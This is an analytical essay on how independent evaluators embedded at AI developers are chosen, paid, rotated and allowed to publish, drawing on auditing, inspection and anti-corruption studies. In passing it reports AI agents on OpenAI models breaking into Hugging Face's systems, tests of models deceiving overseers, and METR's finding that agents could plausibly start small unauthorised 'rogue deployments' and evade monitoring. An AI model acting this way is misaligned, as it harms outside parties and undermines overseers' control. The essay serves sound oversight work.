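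Some people involved with the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, its standard for independent evaluations, which the letter's signatories had also offered as an example of suitable terms. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist. Evaluators that follow it disclose potential conflicts of interest and confirm that they were not under the developer's control. He replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) with a list of loopholes.

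The employment question covers only people who work for the developer or a competitor at the time of the evaluation. It misses someone who left last month, has just finished a consulting contract or is discussing a job. The journal PNAS counts competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman says that one evaluator on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was talking to the company about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. He links to METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have published this even though the checklist question did not require it.

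He also objects that AEF-1 allows a competitor to control an evaluator, although it requires disclosure of the competitor's shares. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, an AI research company in which Anthropic had invested in 2025, as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman notes that the announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Such a stake could make an evaluator too harsh as easily as too lenient, and readers of its report would have to allow for either.

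Disclosure does less to address an evaluator's need for future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who writes a favorable report partly because he fears that the company will not invite him back. An evaluator who owns no shares and accepts no fee could still have this worry, because without access there is nothing to evaluate. The Gujarat reform removed the equivalent fear among auditors by preventing plants from dismissing them. An AI developer could commit in advance to a fixed series of assessments by the same organization and let an outside body decide whether to end the series early.

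These cases show ties, but none shows that a tie changed a finding. Former employees also know where to look, and a rule that excluded everyone with industry experience might leave nobody able to do the work. Bak-Coleman answers that independence depends partly on how it looks to others. He cites METR's own conflict policy, under which the test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would trust the assessment materially less. He expects defenders to reply that donors have given their shares to charity and former employees have sold theirs. Those steps would remove a financial motive but wouldn't change the evaluators' professional background.

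### Who controls publication

In September, Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised "editorial independence". In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as recently as October 5. One of the two people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by October 8.

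The companies feared that evaluators might reveal trade secrets or carry them to a rival. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams as they worked and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time. Readers need some of what a company regards as trade secrets to judge how dangerous a model is, so each side can have a good reason for its position.

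Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from firms it had not worked with before. OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text but would redact confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

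The right to approve a report gives a company more power than the right to redact it. An evaluator can tell readers that a passage has been blacked out, but a company with approval rights can hold back the whole report or press for a gentler tone, and readers may never learn of it. METR (2026) stated at the top of its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the post, so readers could at least take that into account.

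A later investigation shows this influence in more detail. METR and Redwood Research investigated after AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators had planned two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments.

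The evaluators told readers that their conclusions had lost nothing else important. They also acknowledged that they didn't want to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgment calls while drafting and redacting. This is the best evidence that concern about future access influences evaluators, because they were describing their own work. Their disclosure also counts in their favor.

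Staff also have to feel free to talk to evaluators. CNBC reported that OpenAI had fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an employee is unlikely to mention the executive's exception while a company observer is watching.

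The danger is greatest when the people under review choose the redactions. An executive could remove the exception from a report by calling it a security detail. California's law on AI developers already allows a company to withhold a safety report from an officer accused in it, and a contract with evaluators could apply the same rule to their drafts. The evaluators could send the full text to directors outside management, as the Forum's third condition would allow, and publish the number of redactions with the reason for each.

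### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

In September 2026 Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to Reuters, Anthropic said at the time that the details of evaluators' access and reporting were not yet final. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, it can require approval of Faculty's reports.

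Accenture also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic. The Forum's first condition excludes evaluators that do other significant business with the developer. Faculty's appointment could meet that condition only if the partnership is not significant, or if Faculty counts as separate from Accenture, its parent. Even if Faculty's fee is the same whatever it finds, Accenture has a reason to want the review to go smoothly.

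A large consulting company, however, is less likely than a small nonprofit to depend on one developer for its survival. Its staff may also come from outside the circle of charities and evaluators that Bak-Coleman describes, and so be less inclined to take its assumptions for granted. An evaluator with a worse conflict of interest than another could therefore still have a more useful baseline.

### Shared drift

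Shared drift happens when the standards of a whole field move, so reviewers arrive with the same altered standards as the people they review. In reviewer capture, a reviewer who may have started with sound standards comes to share the interests or standards of the organization under review. Replacing a captured reviewer could help, but if the field has drifted, the replacement will probably judge as the last reviewer did.

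Reviewers and developers who studied at the same universities, worked for the same employers and depend on the same donors are likely to have learned what is normal from the same people. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for outside assessments. That protection is weaker if the assessors have the same blind spots. The standards of reviewers and developers could plausibly drift together, but nobody appears to have measured whether AI evaluators judge developers' practices much as the developers' own staff do.

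An evaluator who has always worked in AI may see nothing odd in letting a few executives use the most capable model without outsiders knowing. A bank examiner, used to rules that stop traders from approving their own trades, might object at once. Shared assumptions can also make reviewers too strict. Many evaluators get funding from donors who worry mainly about catastrophic risks, so these evaluators may look hard for such risks and give less attention to more ordinary harms.

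Adding evaluators helps less when they share a background. Suppose each of four evaluators has a 60 percent chance of accepting an unsafe practice. If they judge independently, all four will accept it about 13 percent of the time. If instead they apply a standard they all learned half the time, reaching the same verdict, and judge independently the other half, all four will accept it about 36 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why the value of the Forum's second condition, several organizations with different expertise, depends on where the evaluators come from.

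The scenarios that a company gives to newcomers and long-serving staff can also test its evaluators, who should answer them before meeting anyone at the company. A panel of people who review other industries, such as hospital inspectors or forensic accountants, should answer them too. If the evaluators agree with the company's staff and the panel doesn't, the evaluators may share the staff's baseline. The panel may also have misunderstood the work, as some of the Challenger commissioners did, so the company should explain its reasons and see whether the panel still objects. A review team that includes both kinds of reviewer would have the technical knowledge to understand a practice and someone inclined to question it.

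Readers outside the company can seldom check any of this. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most of the evaluation reports it examined omit the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and the access they had.

### A checklist for choosing reviewers

A company should ask the two sets of questions below separately. An evaluator who has sold all their shares in the company may still see its practices as normal, and an evaluator from another industry may still want another contract from the company.

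To find conflicts of interest:

- Who chose the evaluator, and can the developer drop them after an unfavorable report?
- Who pays, and does the evaluator or its parent company do other business with the developer?
- In the past four years, has anyone on the team worked for the developer or a competitor, consulted for one or discussed a job with one?
- Do team members, their close relatives or the evaluator's donors own shares in an AI developer?
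- Who can redact or delay the report, and who outside management receives the full text?
- Does a second evaluator repeat some of the work without notice?

To find a shared baseline:

- Where did the team members study and work, and how many have spent most of their careers outside AI?
- Did they write down what they would refuse to accept before the company briefed them?
- On the same scenarios, how do their answers compare with those of staff and of reviewers from other industries?
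- Have they read the original versions of the company's safety rules as well as the current ones?
- Which accepted practice would they forbid if they were writing the rules today?
- If they withdrew an objection after hearing the company's reasons, did someone who had not heard those reasons look at it too?

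## How long a reviewer should stay

After a year inside a developer, even an evaluator who arrived with sound standards and no conflict of interest may judge its practices much as the staff do. Rotation limits this drift, but each departure removes someone who has learned how the developer works. Researchers have mostly found gains from sending a new inspector but little benefit from changing financial auditors.

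### Return visits

Florida inspects restaurants regularly, often sending the same inspector back. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, found that a new inspector reports 13 to 18 percent more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after allowing for some inspectors being stricter than others. They think the likely reason is that inspectors pay more attention the first time they see a place.

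Inspectors can become less attentive without their standards drifting. An inspector who stops looking behind the refrigerator may still think that dirt there is a violation, so a reminder could help catch some of the violations missed through familiarity. Florida gave inspectors a handheld device that listed about 1,000 possible violations. Lee and Jin's *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* found that the device raised the number they detected by 11 percent, nearly as much as a change of inspector did. A list would do less against a normalized practice, because it would leave out any problem its writers accepted or never thought of.

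Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied nearly 17,000 audits in which one private company checked working conditions at factories that supply large brands. Teams with at least one member who had audited the factory before reported about 4 percent fewer violations, or 6.2 where the average was 6.5. The comparison is between audits of the same factory, and it allows for factories fixing problems between audits. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so lenient auditors were probably not steering themselves toward familiar factories. The effect is small, and the true figure could be anywhere from almost nothing to about 8 percent. The 4 percent difference was about half as large as the difference between audits that the factory's side paid for and audits that the brand paid for.

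General experience had the opposite effect. Teams reported more violations when their most experienced member had been with the company longer, up to about nine years. The estimates imply that a team whose most experienced member has five years of service reports about a fifth more violations than one whose most experienced member has one year. Replacing an experienced auditor who knows the factory with a beginner who doesn't would therefore lose far more than it gained. Swapping two experienced auditors between factories would keep their general skill and lose only what each knew about one site.

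A simple count of violations gives equal weight to locked emergency exits and unmarked aisles, both of which appeared in the audits that Short and colleagues studied. Short and colleagues also cite earlier research finding that new government inspectors tended to report every violation because they lacked the confidence to judge which were dangerous. A newcomer's longer list might therefore contain more trivial violations but no more serious ones.

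*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, a study of medical device factories by George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah, avoided this problem by measuring recalls of faulty products after Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections. Ball told Today's Medical Developments that fewer violations might simply mean a plant had improved, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate. According to DOTmed (2017), the data covered 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years.

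Ball said in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017) that an investigator's verdict on a first visit predicted later recalls well, but verdicts on return visits were much less informative. Plants also had more recalls after repeat visits, whatever the investigator concluded. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the recall rate rose 21 percent when the same investigator inspected a second time and 57 percent after a third inspection. Siemsen suggested that plants may relax their standards with an investigator they know.

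The figure for third inspections rests on few cases. The study's appendix lists 1,285 second visits by the same investigator but only 171 third visits and 114 later ones. The FDA may also have sent investigators back to plants that already worried them, which would raise the recall rate even if the investigators stayed just as vigilant. Ball and his coauthors estimated that rotation could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20 percent, but the estimate assumes that familiarity causes the recalls.

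### Breaking up a relationship

An older purpose of rotation is to stop reviewers and the people they review from exchanging favors. In the late 1990s the German government decided to rotate officials in posts exposed to corruption, and *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested the idea on students in Bonn.

In each of 30 rounds, a student playing a firm could offer a bribe to a student playing an official. The official received three times what the firm paid, then chose between an honest decision, which gave each player 36 points, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. The corrupt decision also took 3 points from each of the 16 other people in the session. Accepting a bribe carried a 0.3 percent chance that both players would lose everything they had earned.

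Some firms and officials stayed paired for all 30 rounds, and others changed partners every round. With changing partners, the average bribe fell from 2.93 points to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43 to 14 percent. Firms could not reward the same official in the next round, and officials were less likely to return the favor when they received a bribe.

In later experiments, rotation also reduced corruption among officials. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries reciprocated bribes less often when their partners changed. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to reciprocating. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and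 made fewer corrupt decisions.

No real agency could change partners at every meeting, and Abbink left out the cost of training replacements. His result is more relevant to reviewers captured by self-interest than to drift, since a student who took a bribe knew what it was for. The result also concerns individuals, and replacing an evaluator with a colleague from the same organization would not change the organization's wish to be invited back.

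### Auditors who change every five years

American companies must change the partner who leads their financial audit after five years, but can keep the same accounting firm indefinitely. *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017) uses confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms. The published version covers about 3,300 companies and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner from 2008 to 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020).

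Gipper and colleagues looked for signs of poor auditing, including accounts that companies later had to correct and failings that the Board's inspectors found. They also examined accruals, accounting entries that depend partly on managers' estimates and can therefore overstate a company's results. On average, quality did not decline over a partner's five years, and a new partner brought little improvement. The tests could have detected a change in accruals of less than a tenth of a percent of a company's assets per year.

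Companies did announce corrections to past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, which suggests that new partners found some old errors. But the accounts published in those two years were no less likely to contain errors.

Audit hours rose in the first year with a new auditor, while fees fell, and both trends reversed over the following years. CPA Practice Advisor also describes a study by Kuang and colleagues of 171 mandatory auditor changes, which found some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely just after a change. They urged caution because misstatements are rare and their sample was small.

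Five years may be too short for an audit partner's judgment to slip very far. Some support for this comes from Australia, where partners could serve longer terms until a five-year limit began in 2004. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) reports that earlier Australian studies found audits got worse after a partner had served more than seven years, though one found the decline only at smaller audit firms. Biswas and colleagues then examined 25,756 annual accounts from the years since the limit began, and found no pattern over partners' terms and no change when a new partner took over. This could mean that the limit ends each term before the harm begins, or that it has no effect.

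Lennox, Wu and Zhang found a more favorable result in China, in a 2014 study that Biswas and colleagues summarize. Auditors required more corrections to companies' accounts before publication in an outgoing partner's last year and in the successor's first. The increase in the successor's first year is what a fresh look at the accounts would produce. The increase in the outgoing partner's last year suggests that partners correct errors they had let through before they leave, to avoid the embarrassment of a colleague finding them.

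This second effect can occur even if the two partners have the same standards, as long as the successor will look at the predecessor's work and the predecessor cares what the successor thinks. An AI developer could get some of the same benefit by telling evaluators on their first day when their successor will arrive and that the successor will review their open questions.

### Why accounts and inspections may disagree

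The Chinese data, like inspection reports, recorded what auditors did during the audit. The American and Australian studies relied mostly on the published accounts or on later corrections to them. If a new partner makes a company change several entries before publication, the published accounts may look no different from last year's. Accruals also reflect the company's business and its managers' choices, so they are at best an indirect sign of how well auditors checked the accounts.

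Corrections to past accounts have a more serious limitation, because they happen only when somebody concludes that the accounts were wrong. If the outgoing partner, the new partner and the company all accept a doubtful practice, nobody issues a correction, and the practice counts as good accounting. A list of the practices each new partner questioned would show better whether rotation exposes normalized practices, but companies do not publish such lists.

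These points don't prove that rotation works in auditing. A new inspector who reports more problems may be reporting trivial ones, and the Chinese and American studies differ in the companies they cover as well as the measure they use. Gipper and colleagues note that American auditors already face inspections, lawsuits and scrutiny from investors, so rotation has less to correct. Embedded evaluators at AI developers have no comparable oversight yet, so the American result may understate what rotation would do for them.

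### What a successor learns from a predecessor

Audit firms also work to make changes of partner go smoothly. At large clients they often choose the next partner well in advance, and the successor shadows the outgoing partner before taking over. Gipper and colleagues found evidence of this in partners' recorded hours. At large clients, partners' hours rose in the last year of the old partner's term and the new partner did not need extra hours afterwards, while at smaller clients the extra hours came after the change.

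Biswas and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Dodgson and colleagues interviewed 20 American audit partners about the practice. At five of the largest firms, the incoming partner joined the audit a year or more before taking over, as a "relationship partner" who made no decisions.

Having a new reviewer shadow the outgoing one preserves knowledge, but it may also pass on the outgoing reviewer's sense of what is normal. Suppose an outgoing evaluator at an AI developer shows his successor how the company logs the use of its models, and she notices that one executive's team is missing from the log. He tells her that the team has a standing exception, and that when he asked about it last spring, the security staff gave him a reasonable answer. Everything he says may be true, but she has heard the justification before forming her own view of the practice, and she still depends on him to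 learn the rest of the job.

Whether this happens in auditing is uncertain. If shadowing suppresses the benefit of a new partner, the benefit should appear at firms that don't use it. Biswas and colleagues expect smaller audit firms to use shadowing less because they have fewer resources, yet they found no improvement after a change of partner at small firms either. That counts against the explanation, although they measured only accruals, which may miss the benefit at firms of any size.

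A developer can keep most of the knowledge and reduce the risk by changing the order of the handover. For the first two weeks, the successor would work from records and interviews without talking to her predecessor, and list every practice she questioned. Meanwhile, the predecessor would list his open concerns and each practice he had questioned and then accepted. After both lists were written, they would spend two weeks together. At the end, she would mark which of her questions she had dropped and why, and someone outside the evaluation team would read both lists.

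She would waste some of those first two weeks on things her predecessor could have explained in a minute. She might also cause trouble by testing something she did not understand, as the anesthesiologist did with the spinal drain. She should therefore only read and ask questions during those weeks, and leave testing until after the handover.

### Limits in other fields

Most of the large economies now limit how long one partner may lead a company's audit. They also set a cooling-off period, the time a rotated reviewer must stay away before returning. These are the main rules that Biswas and colleagues list:

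| Place | Longest term | Time away |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, Canada | 5 years | 5 years |
| Australia | 5 years | 5 years since December 2023, up from 3 and originally 2 |
| New Zealand | 7 years | 5 years |
| European Union | 7 years | 3 years |
| South Africa | 5 years | 2 years |

The American rule was looser before the Enron collapse. Partners normally spent five years on an audit and then two years off it, but in unusual circumstances the head of the firm could extend a partner's term to seven years if another partner did an in-depth review. An AI developer could copy that exception, because it lets an indispensable person stay while bringing in someone new to check the work.

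When the United States tightened the rule, several large audit firms supported rotation but asked for a shorter time away. Gipper and colleagues cite an objection that a short break lets a partner stay close to the client as a relationship partner and then return to lead the audit again. A cooling-off period for embedded evaluators should therefore also bar them from advising the developer or sitting in on its meetings.

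Resident nuclear inspectors are a closer comparison, since they work at one plant every day. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited a posting to seven years, to protect inspectors' objectivity. Under the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, a senior bank examiner who was responsible for a bank for at least two months of their last year at the regulator may not take paid work from that bank for a year after leaving. The head of the agency can waive the ban in individual cases.

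None of the five conditions the AI Evaluator Forum set in September 2026 limits how long an evaluator may stay or specifies when one may take a job with the developer. The five-to-seven-year limits used elsewhere are probably too long for embedded evaluators, who spend every working day with the developer's staff. Audit partners visit a client during the year but have other clients and an office elsewhere.

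### A schedule for six developers

Suppose an AI developer hosts six evaluators on 18-month terms and replaces one every three months. At any time, two of the six are in their first six months, and the other four have been there long enough to know whom to ask. If the developer instead replaced all six at once every 18 months, the team would spend six months with nobody who knows the company, then a year without newcomers.

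Half a year is a generous estimate of how long an evaluator stays fresh, since the car inspectors who changed garages seem to have adapted within weeks. If an evaluator adapts in one month, this team has an unadapted member only one month in three. However, Biswas and colleagues report that American audit partners told researchers they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. By that standard, nobody on the team would ever understand the developer fully, although much of what someone learned about an AI company three years ago would be out of date.

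Six developers with six evaluators each would need 36 people in post, and 24 of them would finish a term each year. If everyone then had to stay away from all AI developers for two years, 48 more people would be waiting at any time, for a total of 84. In general, the number waiting is

people in post × time away / length of term.

The table applies this to other terms, still with 36 people in post and two years away.

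| Length of term | In their first half-year, per team of six | Leaving each year | Waiting | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 36 | 72 | 108 |
| 18 months | 2 | 24 | 48 | 84 |
| 36 months | 1 | 12 | 24 | 60 |
| 60 months | 0.6 on average | 7 | 14 | 50 |

Copying the American audit rule, with five years on and five off, would need 72 people. The totals leave out handovers and departures. With 18-month terms, 24 people start each year, and if each overlaps with a predecessor for half a month, handovers take up a full year of one person's work. Some people will also leave the field. If a third of those who finish a term do so, the evaluators must recruit and train eight new people a year to keep the schedule going.

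Rotating reviewers is a lot to ask of a field made up mostly of small nonprofits. A bad schedule could make the reviewers worse by filling posts with beginners. The audits that Short and colleagues studied suggest that the loss from inexperience can easily exceed the gain from bringing in someone new.

Far fewer evaluators are needed if the cooling-off period applies only to the developer the evaluator has just left. The same 36 people could then move from one developer to the next and would not return to the first for seven and a half years. Developers would object that an evaluator who arrives straight from a rival may bring its secrets, or take theirs to the next developer. With a six-month gap between postings, some of that information would be out of date, and only 12 people would be waiting at a time. But evaluators who circulate among six similar companies may come to treat whatever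 those companies have in common as normal.

For that reason, it matters what evaluators do during the gap. Six months of reviewing hospitals, banks or power plants would give them other practices to compare with the next developer's. It would also give them an income, which a rule that only keeps them away does not. Whoever funds the evaluations would have to arrange these placements, and other regulators may not want a temporary colleague who has to learn their field.

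A former evaluator can work elsewhere during a break between reviews, but a ban on taking a job with the developer may rule out the only employer offering close to an industry salary. A two-year ban will put off some good candidates. To attract them, the developer could pay part of their salary for those two years through an outside fund, as long as the payment does not depend on what they found.

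### Replacing a person, a team or an organization

Changing one evaluator at a time keeps most of the team's knowledge, but the newcomer joins five people who already agree about what is normal. As the light experiments showed, a false norm can survive several such replacements. Short and colleagues also found that a single returning auditor was associated with fewer reported violations, even when the rest of the team was new to the factory.

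In auditing, larger changes have larger effects, both good and bad. When the lead partner and the partner who reviews the work changed together, companies were more likely to announce a correction to past accounts in the new team's first year. When a company changed its whole audit firm, the new auditors spent many more hours in the first year and more often reported serious weaknesses in the company's financial controls. But the Board's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new firm's work. Gipper and colleagues think the new auditors' unfamiliarity with the client and the need to set up new procedures explain both results, although a new firm's stricter view of the controls could account for some of the additional weaknesses reported.

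In Australia, Biswas and colleagues found that accruals did not improve in the first year after a company changed audit firms, but did improve from the second year to the fifth. A new evaluating organization may therefore need more than a year to become useful, and a developer that changed evaluators every year would have the drawbacks of each change without the benefit. Neither study can show that the change caused the effects, since companies often switch auditors because something has already gone wrong.

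A developer could rotate both individual evaluators and the organizations that supply them. Two organizations would each supply three evaluators, who rotate individually every 18 months. Each organization would stay for six years, with the two starting three years apart. The developer would then always have one organization in its first three years and another in its last three, and the two could disagree. A fixed end date would also give organizations such as METR, which has reviewed Anthropic repeatedly, less reason to worry about being invited back.

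Six developers would need twelve such appointments. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and not all of them could staff one. Some organizations would have to take on several developers, which would spread their assumptions more widely. A developer that can find only one suitable organization could still ask a small group from another field to spend a month on site every year, choosing different people each time.

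A review team could retain some knowledge by having one person serve a longer term, keeping the team's records and explaining how the company's systems work, while the evaluators who decide whether a practice is acceptable rotate on schedule. The record keeper's explanations could still influence the evaluators, so new ones should write their first list before meeting that person too.

Fixed terms also protect reviewers if the developer cannot end them early. Gipper and colleagues found that misstated accounts were more common just before an audit partner left early without an obvious reason such as retirement. They concluded that audit firms sometimes remove partners whose work is poor. A developer might replace an evaluator early for the same reason, or because the evaluator had started asking about the executive's exception. Because the two cases look alike from outside, the evaluator's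 organization should publish the reason for every early departure and let the departing evaluator speak to the board without the developer's managers present.

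## What embedded evaluators at AI developers can see

Term limits for evaluators matter only if the evaluators can see something worth judging. For years, AI developers mostly let outsiders test models shortly before release. OpenAI has done this since GPT-4, and outside groups tested GPT-5 for skills such as hacking, planning laboratory work and deceiving its overseers.

Apollo Research, a group that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests come too late, because a model can do harm while a company is still training it or using it internally, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and norms as on the model. These include whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model and how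 it responds to worrying behavior. Standards would drift in these procedures and norms, and testing a model from outside does not reveal that drift.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's written assessments of its own risks. The first two covered reports on sabotage by models, and one in October 2026 covered misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings. The other two, in May and November 2026, covered successive versions of a section on the risks of AI that automates AI research.

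Each time, Anthropic chose the subject, gathered the evidence and wrote the argument before METR judged the result. A reviewer in this position can find a weak inference or a missing test, but will have trouble finding a practice that Anthropic's staff thought too ordinary to mention. NASA headquarters was in a similar position when it read the shortened O-ring briefing.

Reviewing the same section twice lets METR look for drift. It can compare what Anthropic wrote in February and August, and ask whether a degree of automation that once counted as a warning now counts as normal. METR's work can also bring unwelcome news to people outside the company. METR reported in November that Anthropic was using AI to speed up model development significantly. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), this raised concern about how close companies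 are to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for regulation.

METR staff have also spent three weeks testing the systems that monitor AI agents at Anthropic and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI, where a Redwood Research employee joined them. Both times, the outsiders found weaknesses that the company had not fixed. The collaboration at Anthropic depended on the initiative of one employee, who started it.

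The public learned much less from the OpenAI exercise than the company did. According to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not disclose those redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

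### Four developers in one month

From mid-February to mid-March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the text the models write as they reason, and information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very robust.

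This assessment gave METR something like the advantage that Stephen Bolsin had at Bristol, since it could see how several organizations did the same work. METR could have noticed if three developers investigated every alarm within a day and the fourth let alarms pile up for a month. Readers might not have learned of it, because METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with developers and that this had affected the design of the exercise and its judgment during it. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions.

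The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considers this an improvement on earlier arrangements. But each company could withdraw without explanation until it approved the use of its information. METR wrote a private report for each company before that point, so a company could read the findings about itself and then withdraw. People outside the exercise cannot tell whether a fifth developer did so.

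METR could make more use of the comparison without publishing it, by telling a developer in a private report that the other three require something it does not, and asking why. That would reveal drift at a single company, but it would miss a standard that all four had abandoned.

### What "employee-like access" means

On September 12, 2026, after Dario Amodei had pledged to host embedded evaluators at Anthropic, Sam Altman promised that those at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. He did not specify how much access that meant, and employees' access varies. An engineer on one team often cannot open another team's files, and a new recruit may see very little for months.

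METR gave a clearer definition in October, writing that outside researchers should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee "studying similar questions would typically have", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum's letter had asked for much the same in September.

Even this definition leaves out much of what an employee learns at work. She can ask the person at the next desk why a form has no signature, and she reads her colleagues' messages all day. This informal information may matter less than the code for judging whether a model is dangerous, but it probably matters more for judging whether a group's standard has moved, because people seldom write formal documents about things they no longer find strange.

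### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Much of the work concerns checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks.

| Evaluator | Extent | Subject | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|---|---|
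| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and records, monitoring systems, flagged behavior, some researchers |
| METR | One training run; a broader check of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of the model's behavior in training and testing, monitoring records |
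| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents, some researchers |
| Goodfire | A continuing collaboration | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to a TechCrunch story relayed in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee not on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Transluce can likewise speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organizations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

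A company has sensible reasons to choose whom evaluators interview. An evaluator with a few weeks on site wants to meet people who know the answers, and other staff may not know which information is secret. But the choice also determines whose baseline the evaluator hears. In the earlier example of a company with 500 staff, 41 still saw it as outsiders do. If evaluators interviewed 20 employees at random, they would meet one or two of those 41 on average, with about a 17 percent chance of meeting none. If the company instead picks 20 people who can explain the work well, it will pick people who have been there long enough to do so, and the evaluators may meet none of the 41.

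An agreement could fix this by reserving a few interviews for employees whom the evaluators draw at random from the staff, including some who joined in the past month. Random selection would also hide which employees had something to say. Under Apollo's present rule, an employee who has noticed an executive's standing exception and is not on the list must tell OpenAI that she wants to talk before she can explain why.

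The publication terms are more favorable to evaluators than those of the three-week exercise. Apollo plans two public reports, one on whether training encourages models to undermine control and one on testing, internal use and detection. According to the announcement quoted in thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect what they can judge. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this freedom to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

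Transluce's staff work on site and will publish a report, but it cannot include results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's post, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, describes the conditions its staff work under. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. This rule prevents Apollo from publishing one employee's misunderstanding as a finding. It works better for claims about test results than for claims about habits, because a habit may have left no record for Apollo to find, and the manager OpenAI asks may honestly think there is nothing to confirm. Apollo could still publish how many times OpenAI declined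 to confirm something and the subject each time.

### Whose standard each evaluator brings

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests, so it could notice if the company's idea of a good result had shifted, as NASA's idea of a safe depth of erosion did. Six weeks gives its staff little time to absorb OpenAI's habits or to learn the reasons for them. The longer assessment intended for 2027 would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This is the part of the November agreements that comes closest to an examination of the company's own decisions.

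METR can compare OpenAI with three other large developers, and it sets its own priorities within the training run it examines. But OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreement is "less expansive" than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed.

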